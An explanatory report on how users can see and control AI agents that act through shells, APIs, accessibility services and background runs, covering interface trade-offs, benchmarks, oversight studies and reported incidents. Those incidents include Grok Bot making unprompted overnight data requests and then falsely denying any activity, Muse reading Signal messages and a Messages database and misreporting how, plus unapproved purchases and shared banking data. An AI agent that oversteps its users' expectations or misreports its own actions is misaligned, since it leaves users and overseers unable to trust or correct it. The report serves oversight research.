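# How users can see and control AI agents that act through system-level interfaces

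## What are system-level interfaces, and why are agents that use them harder to watch?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with tools. People use agents to sort mail, edit files, book meetings and write software, usually on their own computers or through their own accounts. Some agents, called graphical agents, work roughly as a person would, clicking and typing in the windows of ordinary applications. Many agents also run commands in a shell (the text interface to an operating system), change files directly, or send requests straight to a service such as a calendar or a mailbox. They do this through system-level interfaces, which let software act without using an application's visible controls, so much of what an agent does through them never appears on the screen.

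Visibility is a user's ability to learn what an agent did, when, and on whose instruction. Control is her ability to limit, stop or reverse what it does. The two are related, since a person can hardly stop an action she does not know about, but a user can have one without much of the other. She might watch an agent closely with few means of restraining it, or confine it tightly and see almost nothing of its work.

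### The loop and the routes out of it

The language model in an agent never touches the computer itself. It produces text, and some of that text has the form of a tool call, a request to run a command or use a service. A control program (developers say "harness" or "scaffolding") reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, gives the cycle for an agent that works a screen. The control program sends the model a task, receives a list of actions, performs them in order, takes a new screenshot and returns it, and goes round again until the model stops asking for actions. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the same cycle as two formulas:

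aₜ ∼ π(· | q, hₜ)  and  (sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = S(sₜ, aₜ)

Here q is the task, hₜ is the history of observations and actions so far, π is the agent, and aₜ is the action it chooses. S is the software, which moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ and returns a new observation oₜ₊₁.

The user's only role in this process is to write q. The observation goes back to the model, and a person sees it only if the developers of the control program have provided a display. What the person sees can also differ from what the model receives. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent could issue up to sixteen inputs before the next screenshot, so someone watching the screen could have seen intermediate states that the model never received.

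What a user sees depends on the route a tool call takes. When the agent works through the graphical interface, she sees nearly everything it does, as the pointer moves, menus open and text appears in a form. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex works this way on Windows. It takes over the active desktop session, and the user cannot do other work on the machine until it finishes.

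An agent can use the shell and the file system to rename four hundred photographs with one command. A user who has the agent's window open may see the command and any output, but she sees nothing on the desktop until she opens the folder.

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations a service offers to other programs, each with a fixed name and fixed inputs. A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and one such service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets a service present its operations to any agent as tools. When an agent answers an email through a connector, it doesn't open a mail window. The user might see a line in the chat, and later the reply in the sent folder.

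Accessibility services, built for screen readers and similar aids, let a program read another program's windows as a tree of buttons, fields and labels, and operate those controls. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a hands-on test from April 2026, attributed much of Codex's precision on the Mac to this tree, with screenshots and simulated clicks as a fallback. When an agent works this way, a user might see a window change while her own pointer stays still, or miss the change because another window covers it.

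A background service has no window. The operating system starts it at a set time or keeps it running from login, so an agent that runs this way can act when nobody is at the desk. Scheduling has much the same effect. OpenAI announced in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) that Codex could schedule future work for itself and wake up to continue it over days or weeks.

An agent may also run on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* distinguishes a browser inside the app, where the user and ChatGPT see the same page, from a cloud browser that runs remotely and can continue web tasks in the background. Nothing on the user's desktop shows the cloud browser working. Its results appear in the chat or on the websites it used.

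The user seldom chooses which interface an agent uses. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, its agent Claude uses a connector if one exists, then tries a browser, and uses the screen when neither will work. This order is largely for speed, since pulling messages through a Slack connector takes seconds and reading them off the screen takes much longer. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the manual page for Codex's screen control, likewise recommends a plugin or an MCP server over the screen for data access and repeatable operations. Agents therefore work off-screen by default wherever a connector exists, and each new connector leaves users a little less to watch.

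Even when an agent is explicitly assigned an interface, a user cannot tell from the settings alone which route it took. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (August 2026) tested seven control programs and five models on one software task. When it checked whether agents kept to the tools they had, only six of twenty-one runs had used the attached MCP tools exclusively. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a reasoning model given both a screen and MCP tools tended to use the screen. It called a tool on fewer than one task in five, and on fewer than one in four where a suitable tool was available.

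### One meeting, scheduled two ways

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares how two kinds of agent schedule a one-hour meeting on Google Calendar at 4 p.m. on 8 March. An agent that uses the programming interface has a description of the calendar's operations in its prompt. The model picks the operation that creates an event and fills in the title, date, time and length. The control program then creates the meeting by sending the call with the user's credentials. A graphical agent opens the calendar's web page, finds the day, fills in the fields and clicks to save, looking at the screen again as it goes.

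Suppose the model has the wrong day. Someone watching the graphical agent could see the form open under 9 March and stop the agent before the last click. With the programming call, the user can't see the mistake until the entry has been made, and then only if they happen to look at that day.

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, compare the two kinds of agent on nine dimensions:

| Dimension | Agent that calls programming interfaces | Graphical agent |
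|---|---|---|
| Modality | Works from text descriptions of operations | Works from screenshots or accessibility trees |
| Reliability | Generally higher, with well-defined operations | Lower, because of misread screens and changed layouts |
| Efficiency | Can finish a complex task in one call | Needs many clicks and keystrokes |
| Availability | Only operations that developers have published | Any visible control |
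| Flexibility | Bound to existing operations | Adapts to new or unexposed features |
| Security | Manageable, with rules for each operation | Riskier, with broad access to the interface |
| Maintainability | Stable while the service keeps its versions | Prone to break when designers change the interface |
| Transparency | Steps often hidden behind the scenes | Steps visible one by one |
| Human-like interaction | None | Imitates a person's actions on the screen |

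Zhang and colleagues analyzed how the two kinds of agent work, but did not measure what users understood when watching them. The row on transparency therefore describes what a display shows, which may be more than a person takes in.

The rows on security and transparency favor different interfaces. A service can set authentication, access rules and a rate limit separately for each operation. In the calendar case, a credential could let the agent create events but not delete them. A graphical agent in a signed-in browser has no such limits. It can press any button the user could, including destructive ones, because designers built the interface for people and gave it few ways to restrict automated clicks. Anthropic describes a small case in which a click gets around a permission. If Claude clicks a link in a mail application, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never allowed Claude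 to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening.

A programming interface allows finer limits on an agent than the screen does, but it hides the agent's steps, and some control depends on seeing them. Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage of graphical agents that users can intervene and adjust the work as it unfolds. A series of clicks leaves time for this, but a single call finishes before anyone could object, so a user who relies on programming interfaces has to set limits beforehand.

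In 1997 the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes publicly debated whether people should operate software themselves or delegate to agents, and the magazine *interactions* printed the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which a person acts on visible objects in small, reversible steps and sees each result at once. He thought that people wanted software they could predict and control, and that delegation blurred who was responsible. Maes replied that computing had become too large and changeable for untrained users to handle every object by hand, and that an agent could act for them while they attended to something else. She did not want agents to replace the visible interface, and she accepted that users had to be able to understand and control them. A graphical agent combines parts of both positions, since it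 does the work for the user but does it on the kind of display Shneiderman defended. However, direct manipulation gives its feedback to whoever is acting, which is now the model, so the user is at most watching.

### Graphical agents out of sight

Graphical agents on the Mac often no longer work on a display that somebody can see, so their clicks aren't necessarily more visible than calls to a system-level interface. When OpenAI updated Codex in April 2026, it gave the agent its own cursor and let several agents work in a user's applications in parallel without interfering with what she was doing. A MacStories reviewer had Codex scroll through Slack, a social-media timeline and a news reader and write a report on all three while he dealt with his email. Another of his tasks, creating and testing automations, was still running after six hours.

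Other developers followed quickly. A week after OpenAI's announcement, *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) presented an open-source driver that lets any agent operate Mac applications in the background without moving the user's cursor or keyboard focus. Anthropic has made background windows the default for Claude on macOS 15 and later. To have Claude take over the screen instead, the user has to find a setting called "Full control".

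The most extreme case is an agent working on a locked computer. According to OpenAI's manual page in May 2026, a user could allow Codex to work after her Mac had locked. Codex briefly unlocked the machine, covered every display while it worked, and locked the machine again if anyone touched the keyboard or pointer. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reproduced a picture of the overlay, which read "Codex is Using Your Mac". The overlay usefully keeps strangers from reading the desktop, but it also keeps anyone standing at the machine from seeing what the agent is doing as it clicks through windows. They can see only that an agent is active. The agent's actions are also hidden from people at the machine when an agent has its own desktop or account.

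A graphical agent that runs out of view loses the advantage listed in Zhang and colleagues' table but still has the weakness. Codex needs the operating system's screen recording and accessibility permissions to operate a Mac's applications. According to heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*, these permissions let the app do essentially anything on the computer. Codex and Claude themselves set narrower limits by asking the user about each application before using it. These prompts restore a good deal of control, but only over whole applications, so a user who allows the calendar program allows the agent to use every button in it.

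Shell agents can leave a better record than agents that click. If the control program prints each command as it runs, the user gets an exact, ordered text that she can reread later, whereas a click leaves no such record unless somebody captures the screen. She has to be able to read the commands, and one printed line may start a script that touches thousands of files. This visibility is only partial, but for a programmer it may be better than watching a cursor move. In the Codex app, some work done through a graphical interface can even be harder to review than work done without one. The app has a review pane for changes to a project, but OpenAI warns that changes made through desktop applications may not appear there until they are saved to disk and the project tracks them.

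Watching an agent's clicks can also mislead. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act on the world, notes that the meaning of a click depends on window focus, timing, notifications and hidden application state, while a programming call can carry precise arguments. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs of graphical agents and found agents that performed a plausible sequence of steps and declared success without checking whether the file had been saved or exported, so the run would have looked complete to someone watching.

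How much a user can see therefore depends less on the kind of interface than on what the control program displays or records, and on whether the user is there to read it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that an agent that switches between programming calls and the screen follow the same rules, and keep the same record of where each action came from, in both cases.

### What the visible route costs

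If agents did far better through programming interfaces, a user who insisted on the screen would have to accept more failed tasks, as was the case a few years ago. On OSWorld, a widely used test of 369 computer tasks, the best agent in the original study succeeded on less than 12.2%, against 72.4% for people. Later scores are higher, but they only partly measure how well agents use the screen. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal and that an agent can complete another 30% by substituting commands and scripts for much of the clicking. To isolate the effect of the interface, a test has to give the same model the same task through both the screen and a programming interface.

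Aggarwal and Welleck did so in November 2026, with models from Google's Gemini Flash line. They had built four applications for competitions in computer vision, and they let the agent use the operations of each application either through the screen or through a text-based programming interface. All scores run from 0 to 100:

| Task | Programming interface | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
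| Finding a described place in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Finding a place by talking with a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Marking a described part of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Marking described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The scores are within four points of each other, and the screen scored higher twice. So a capable model can work through a screen with little loss of task success when the software offers the same operations both ways. It is uncertain how far this applies to a user's mail and spreadsheets, because none of the four tasks resembles office work and the applications were purpose-built. The comparison also used a subset of tasks and has no error margins, so the differences of about one point are weak evidence. Aggarwal and Welleck also acknowledge that efficiency "may differ" between the two interfaces, but they give no figures.

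Zhou and colleagues compared graphical and command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 ordinary applications, such as LibreOffice, Chrome and Audacity. The best graphical agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and took 456 seconds on average. The best command-line agent, which ran on a newer model, completed 48.2% and took 188 seconds. Three models were tested with both interfaces. Each completed at least about twice as many tasks through the screen as through the command line, but took 18% to 79% longer.

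The visible route's win is less clear than it looks because the command-line agents were handicapped. Zhou and colleagues limited them to a prepared set of commands for each application and barred them from editing files directly, and those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks that decided success. After the commands were repaired, the best command-line agent completed 69.3% of the tasks in 163 seconds each. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because they used the same checks to find what to repair. Which route succeeds more often seems to depend mostly on how complete the commands are.

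The difference in time is harder to remove. When Zhou and colleagues gave the graphical agent step-by-step directions through the menus on 176 of the tasks, its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate hardly changed. Working through the screen also takes a lot of computing. *Screenshots or Tools?* found that screenshots make up most of what a hybrid agent's model has to process. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs* gives a far higher estimate, but Reflex sells the programming-interface alternative and tested only one administration panel.

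Time matters more to the user than the computing bill, because she has to be present to see the steps. At Zhou and colleagues' averages, a task takes seven and a half minutes with the best graphical agent and about three with the best command-line agent using its original commands. If the agent needs the foreground, as Codex did on Windows in June 2026, she cannot use the machine while it works. Vaughan concluded that Codex users on Windows were meant to start the task and follow it from a phone or another computer.

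## What have agents done without their users knowing?

Few people will watch an agent for seven minutes, so much of what agents do goes unobserved. In autumn 2026, several reports about xAI's Grok Bot and Meta's Muse described users who learned afterwards, more or less by accident, what their agents had done. The evidence is uneven. For Grok Bot, a security company logged every request, while the reports on Muse rely on complaints from Meta's own staff, tests by Reuters, and what one journalist found on his Mac.

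### Grok Bot's overnight requests

xAI introduced Grok Bot in August 2026 as an assistant that takes over whole jobs. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, each bot has its own computer in the cloud of Cursor, a company that SpaceX bought that month, and can go on working after the user has shut her own machine. xAI meant the bots to act unasked. xAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) lists "work that starts without a prompt" among the features of the design, and in its launch announcement xAI promised that bots would grow more proactive over time.

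The security company NewCore gave its employees Grok Bot accounts and connected them to Google Calendar, Gmail, Slack, the code host GitHub, the note-keeping service Notion and other tools. Between the bots and these tools it placed its own gateway, a service that can log, hold or refuse each request an agent makes to an account. The gateway held the bots' requests until the owner approved them on a phone, and dropped any that went unanswered for three minutes. Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* reports that the connections also let the bots send email, change calendar events and post in Slack.

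One employee asked the bot for the day's schedule. A few hours after that conversation ended, the bot requested the calendar again without being asked, and the gateway sent an alert to the employee's phone. To check the finding, NewCore's researchers connected a second bot to the gateway on a colleague's account and had the colleague use it normally.

Socialmag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* retells the second case hour by hour from NewCore's full report. The colleague spent an afternoon giving the bot limited jobs, such as reviewing proposed code changes and sending a summary to Slack, and approved each read from a phone. The bot offered to do some of this work regularly, proposing a morning briefing, a nightly count of code changes, repeats of other analyses, and accepting meeting invitations. The colleague declined all four. According to Cybernews'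 *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*, the bot answered, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins."

The conversation ended at 4:14 p.m. At 7:46 the next morning, the colleague's phone showed a request to read the calendar. Requests for email, GitHub and other services followed. In two bursts that morning, the bot requested access to every application it had ever been connected to.

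NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) counts 31 unprompted requests from two bots over five days, some made while an owner's laptop was closed and asleep. All 31 were requests to read data, and none succeeded because nobody approved them. Both bots first requested a calendar about four hours after setup, then again an hour later and again the next morning. Two people with different tasks saw the same pattern, so the cause was probably a timer on the provider's side, not anything they had typed.

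Neither employee could have learned of these requests from Grok Bot itself. The requests were not in the chat history, the platform sent no notification, and owners could not look up a record of individual background runs. According to Cursor's documentation, the sidebar does mark a bot that has a question, a new result or work in progress, and users can turn on notifications for when a bot finishes or is waiting for them. But these signs are built around tasks and results, so a check-in that reads a calendar and finds nothing to suggest would leave the user with no result to notice.

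Socialmag points out that the two employees did know about the requests, because the gateway alerted them. Without a gateway, the same requests would have gone straight through to the mailbox or calendar, and the account's owner would have seen no alert and nothing in the chat.

NewCore describes two ways an unnoticed read can harm a user, even though reading a calendar changes nothing in it. The agent's provider keeps what the agent reads in transcripts and logs, which may later leak. An email or calendar invitation can also contain planted instructions, which the agent may follow. Both risks exist even when the user is present, but a user who doesn't know the agent read something can't connect it to a later problem.

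### What xAI replied, and what remains in dispute

NewCore wrote to xAI's support team on 4 November. The next day, according to the correspondence in NewCore's report, support confirmed that the calls were built-in background check-ins and that neither users nor administrators could turn them off. On 12 November xAI added a switch called "Proactive messages" for team administrators, but left the check-ins on by default.

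xAI had disclosed part of this beforehand. Its documentation described a main bot that checks in on its own and warned that muting notifications does not stop the checks, and the platform's changelog mentioned brief background wakes. Neither told users, according to NewCore, that the bot would read their connected accounts during those wakes. A careful reader could have known that the bot woke up at night without knowing that it opened her mail.

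NewCore sells the gateway that caught the requests, and its press release recommends putting such a gateway in front of every agent. Its detailed observations cover two accounts, and no outsider has publicly verified the logs behind its count of 31. There is better evidence that the check-ins happened, because xAI changed the product in response and its changelog of 16 November mentions the new switch.

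NewCore also calls the requests "unauthorized", which is harder to settle. Nobody had requested or approved these particular reads, but the employees had connected the applications, and on most services that gives the agent permission to use them whenever it runs. xAI treated the check-ins as a feature working as designed, and NewCore says it found no software vulnerability.

The colleague had declined four offers of recurring tasks, and some headlines reported that the bot had carried on after its owner told it to stop. But the background check-ins were a separate function, which xAI's servers started, and refusing an offer in the chat had no effect on them. The colleague had little chance of knowing this, because the bot had just said it would stop offering "recurring check-ins", and xAI's support team used nearly the same words for the function that kept running.

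### The bot's false answer

When NewCore's researchers asked the bot about its activity, it said it had made no calls to the applications. Cybernews reports that the bot also said it had been idle overnight. The gateway's log contradicts both statements.

NewCore suggests that the model probably could not see its own background runs. xAI's servers started the check-ins outside the conversation. If the platform never copied them into the history it gave the model, the model had no information about them. It should have answered that it could not tell, but it confidently denied them, as language models often do when the text in front of them contains no sign of an event. Under this explanation, the answer was false but not a deliberate lie.

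If the model has no access to its background runs, it will give the same answer whether or not they took place, so its answer is not evidence. For the user, this is hardly better than a lie. Asking the agent is the obvious thing for a worried user to do, and for many people it is the only thing they know how to do. A user who gets a clear "no" may be worse off than one who never asked, because she now has a reason to stop looking.

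A developer could fix this fault by adding the background runs to the history that the model reads, though the model might still summarise that history wrongly.

### Signal messages on a Mac and an Android phone

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that shops, books appointments and manages messages. People have downloaded it more than ten million times. Users connect some applications to it individually. During setup, they also grant it general permissions on their devices, such as access to notifications on a phone or to the accessibility service on a Mac.

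IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* summarises an investigation of Muse that Reuters published in November. A Meta employee said that Muse had unexpectedly reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had not knowingly connected to Muse. Reuters then worked with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages when nobody had connected the app to it. They asked Muse to read the messages on each of three devices.

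On the Android phone, Muse got the contents through its permission to read notifications. An application with that permission receives the text of every notification, including a message and its sender if the messaging application displays them. On the Mac, Muse combined the accessibility service with screenshots, using permissions from its initial setup. The iPhone blocked the attempt. Nothing in the tests suggested that Muse had broken Signal's encryption, which protects messages as they travel between devices. Once Signal decrypts a message and displays it, any program with permission to read the screen can read it too.

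The tests showed that Muse could read Signal and by what routes, but Reuters requested the messages each time. The only evidence that Muse read messages unasked is the employee's account, and nobody has published a log of what Muse did on her device. One of the same routes would be enough to explain the reminder.

None of this required Signal to be among the employee's connected applications, so a user who checked that list to see what Muse could reach would have got the wrong impression. She would also have had to check her notification, accessibility and screen recording permissions, and understand that each one covers many applications at once.

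The employee found out only because Muse mentioned the message. If Muse had read it without mentioning it, she would have had no reason to investigate. Users can at least sometimes tell that an agent has read private material when its suggestions draw on that material, but not when it stores the material or uses it in some less obvious way.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the reported cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse could enter other applications only through permissions that users had explicitly granted. El Destape's *La grave falla interna en la nueva inteligencia artificial de Meta* likewise concludes that Muse did not break through any barrier in the tests and used the access its user had given. According to GSMinfo's *ИИ-агент Meta прочитал переписку в Signal, к которой не имел доступа*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called releasing agents with such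 wide access to people's devices "technologically reckless", and Signal began restricting AI assistants two days after the cases were reported. Google responded that Android users have to grant notification access deliberately. Apple had just tightened the Mac's rules in a test version of macOS by separating accessibility access from broader control of the device, but permissions that users had already granted stayed in force.

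None of these replies contradicts the test results. Meta and Whittaker disagree about what users agree to when they let an assistant use the accessibility service. Meta considers this explicit permission to access whatever the service can reach, but the employee had not understood it as permission to read Signal.

### Jason Aten's message database

In another case, it is unclear whether the agent had permission. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* describes what happened to Jason Aten, a writer for Inc., in the month Muse launched. He had installed Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing new agents, and had asked it to help him find article ideas. Aten says he did not give it Full Disk Access, the Mac permission a program should need before it can read the Messages database.

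Aten had been texting a podcast co-host about the new iPhone and his decision to keep last year's model. Muse suggested the subject would make a good article and offered to research it. Until then, he had seen no sign that Muse had accessed the conversation.

Aten asked Muse how it knew. Muse replied that its Mac version could read incoming notifications and had passed the context to the iPhone application, and that it had no access to his chat history. The notification explanation was possible, since Muse used notifications to read Signal messages in Reuters' Android test. But Aten kept looking and found that Muse was syncing a local Messages database and had reached row 187,462. Notifications can account for a few recent messages, but not for a sync that far along.

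Muse's answer also seems to have been false, but Muse admitted that it had seen the conversation and gave a plausible explanation of how, whereas Grok Bot denied that anything had happened. A less persistent user would probably have accepted Muse's answer. Such an answer is harder to catch than a denial because part of it may be true.

It remains unclear how Muse reached the database. David Singleton, a Meta executive, responded with a series of posts that Tom's Hardware said appeared to blame Aten. Aten may have granted Full Disk Access by mistake, though Tom's Hardware thinks this unlikely. The case would then resemble the Signal one, in which the user did not realise what a broad permission covered. If Aten did not grant Full Disk Access, Muse bypassed an operating system protection, which would be much more serious. The evidence comes from one person's machine, and the row number shows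 how far the sync had gone but not what Muse did with the messages.

### Bank balances from nowhere

Reuters also reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. In one, an employee was discussing fishing conditions with Muse when it interrupted with what it presented as account balances at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or talked to it about banking. Other employees received messages about childcare requests they had not made and orders they had not placed.

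Meta attributed many of these messages to hallucination, in which a language model produces false statements that sound right, and said it had already dealt with the problem. Reuters could not determine whether the figures were made up or belonged to other users. A member of Meta's superintelligence team had told colleagues that the hallucinations tended to be about money and security, which is consistent with Meta's explanation but does not prove it.

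Unlike Grok Bot's denial, which left out real events, these messages may have described events that never happened. A person who reads an unexplained bank balance cannot tell from the message whether the agent invented the number or disclosed a stranger's account. Checking would require a record of where the figures came from, which only Meta could hold. Meta says its employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so customers may have seen these messages more or less often than staff did.

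### Actions within the agent's permission

In some reported cases, agents used access they clearly had in ways that surprised their users. In October, a technology executive connected Grok Bot to his bank account and then discovered that it had shared his personal banking information in a company Slack channel, according to Cybernews. A user may want an assistant to look at their bank account and to write to their colleagues, but not to share their banking information with those colleagues.

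In two of the posts, Meta employees described purchases they had not agreed to. One reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay, and another ended up with premium dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200. Muse is designed to book and buy things, so the ability to do so came with the product.

These three people were bound to find out eventually, because a Slack post, a reservation and an insurance bill are all visible to somebody. By then, the colleagues could have read the post, and the stay was non-refundable. When an agent only reads data, it leaves nothing behind that the user would normally come across. Both NewCore employees learned of the reads from a gateway that few private users have, and Aten found the database sync because he was testing the agent and distrusted its answer.

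### How often does this happen?

Nobody can work out from these reports how often Muse acts without its users' knowledge. Comparing two dozen internal posts with ten million downloads doesn't show that trouble is very rare, because the posts came from Meta's employees, who used other versions of Muse, and many of them wrote in a group set up to collect feedback. The number of employees who used Muse without complaint is not public. The posts also leave out the cases that matter most here, in which Muse read something and the employee didn't notice.

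There is also pressure to publicize failures more than cases where an agent does what its user asked. Journalists look for striking failures, and NewCore has a product to sell.

We can infer more about other users from a report that identifies a mechanism than from a report of a single mishap. The Grok Bot check-ins were a standard function that no customer could turn off before 12 November, and NewCore later found them on several other accounts it checked, so they probably affected most users who had connected their accounts. The routes that Reuters tested should also work on other Macs and Android phones where the owner has granted Muse the same permissions, unless Signal or the operating system has since blocked them. A single unexplained booking is not enough to infer that other users were affected, because a rare model error or a misunderstanding by the employee could have caused it.

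Even for Grok Bot, NewCore's log can't be used to estimate how often a bot would read a mailbox it could access, because NewCore's gateway blocked every request. Two bots made 31 requests in five days, or about three a day each. If a bot's first read had succeeded, it might have stopped there, or it might have found something in the mailbox that led it to read more.

A proper estimate of how common unprompted actions are would need either the providers' own records or a large sample of ordinary accounts, with independent logging and an agreed definition of an unprompted action. NewCore tried the second approach on a single account with its second bot. In the meantime, NewCore advises customers to ask each provider what kinds of runs its servers can start without the user, and where the user can see those runs.

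## How well do people notice what an agent has done?

Most of the users in these reports had no record of the agent's work to look at, and they might not notice much in one even if they were given it. People who study automation had similar doubts long before language models existed. According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when a machine takes over routine work, the person becomes its supervisor and gets less of the practice needed to step in when the machine fails.

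Later researchers found two more effects, which Dissanayake and colleagues also review. People who supervise a reliable machine come to check it less, which is called automation complacency. They also lose track of what the machine is doing, so they are worse at stepping in when something goes wrong. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. Complacency isn't always careless, because someone who has checked fifty correct results has some reason to expect the next one to be correct, and checking it takes time she had hoped to save.

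### Code that looked fine

Dissanayake's co-authors include Pattie Maes, who argued for agents in the 1997 debate with Ben Shneiderman. The team began by interviewing twelve regular users of generative AI, eight students and four professionals, about times they had accepted its output without examining it carefully. They checked less when the stakes were low or they were in a hurry, and some checked less after a run of good results. One scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Another rarely looked at what an agent was doing "unless it is not working".

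Some users knew they were cutting corners, and one called it a problem of discipline. Others realised only after something had plainly gone wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist. Users could also keep busy without thinking about the work, by approving each step or telling the agent to fix whatever had broken.

People can't report lapses they never noticed, so the team next ran an experiment with planted errors. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least basic Python, each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. Their work had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

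The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the less obvious requirements. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem.

Participants readily found the visible failures, which is unsurprising because a failed check kept them from starting the next task. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

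After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect. In the first round of tasks, confidence averaged 4.12 when they missed a defect and 4.30 when they fixed it, so their confidence was almost no indication of whether they needed to check again.

Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. The table follows participants through the silent-defect tasks, which came in two rounds:

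| What participants did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

The biggest drop in both rounds is between how often participants checked something and how often they checked something relevant. Many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, and neither was likely to help. In one task the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. To expose this by testing, a participant had to enter a charge with an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero. In five of the 71 cases, participants produced output that showed the defect but did not realize what it meant.

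Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often than before, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, even though many had just learned they had missed something.

Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Delegating every day apparently does not teach people to catch errors, because they need to know the work itself to do that. An ordinary user whose agent runs shell commands is no better placed than the beginners.

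People may briefly pay closer attention after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, users whose agents nearly always succeed will rarely be at their most alert.

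The team also recorded eye movements, heart rate and typing to see whether software could detect that someone had stopped paying attention. Neither eye movements nor heart rate was a reliable sign. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Clicks and keystrokes are therefore poor evidence that someone is supervising an agent.

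The 39% figure is specific to these defects. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. In other ways, participants had it easier than most users, with one function to judge, a written list of requirements, and all of the agent's code on the screen. A user whose agent runs a command that finishes without an error message may have none of these.

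Many organisations still depend on such checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 agent systems in use rely mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. An agent's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much work its supervisor must do.

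### How experienced developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee the agents they use at work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and thirteen had programmed for seven years or more, so they were about as well prepared to supervise an agent as anyone.

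The users did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions for it, and one kept a list of things it must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test one at a time. They talked most about reviewing the result after the agent had finished.

The developers seldom watched an agent at work. Most never looked at its reasoning while it ran, and the others only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished each one quickly. The developers noticed trouble from rough signs instead, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that giving an agent new directions midway did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

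Reviewing the code afterwards was also difficult, because there was a lot of it and the developers, who had not written it, had only a shallow understanding of it. One spent quite some time working out how to make a change as small as adjusting a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to reread everything because the agent might have changed other parts too.

One developer read and approved every line, but others took shortcuts. Some reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues describe all passed the checks. Others skimmed the agent's summaries or compared what it had done with the reasons it gave. One developer thought those reasons were wrong about a tenth of the time and that the agent sounded just as confident when they were wrong.

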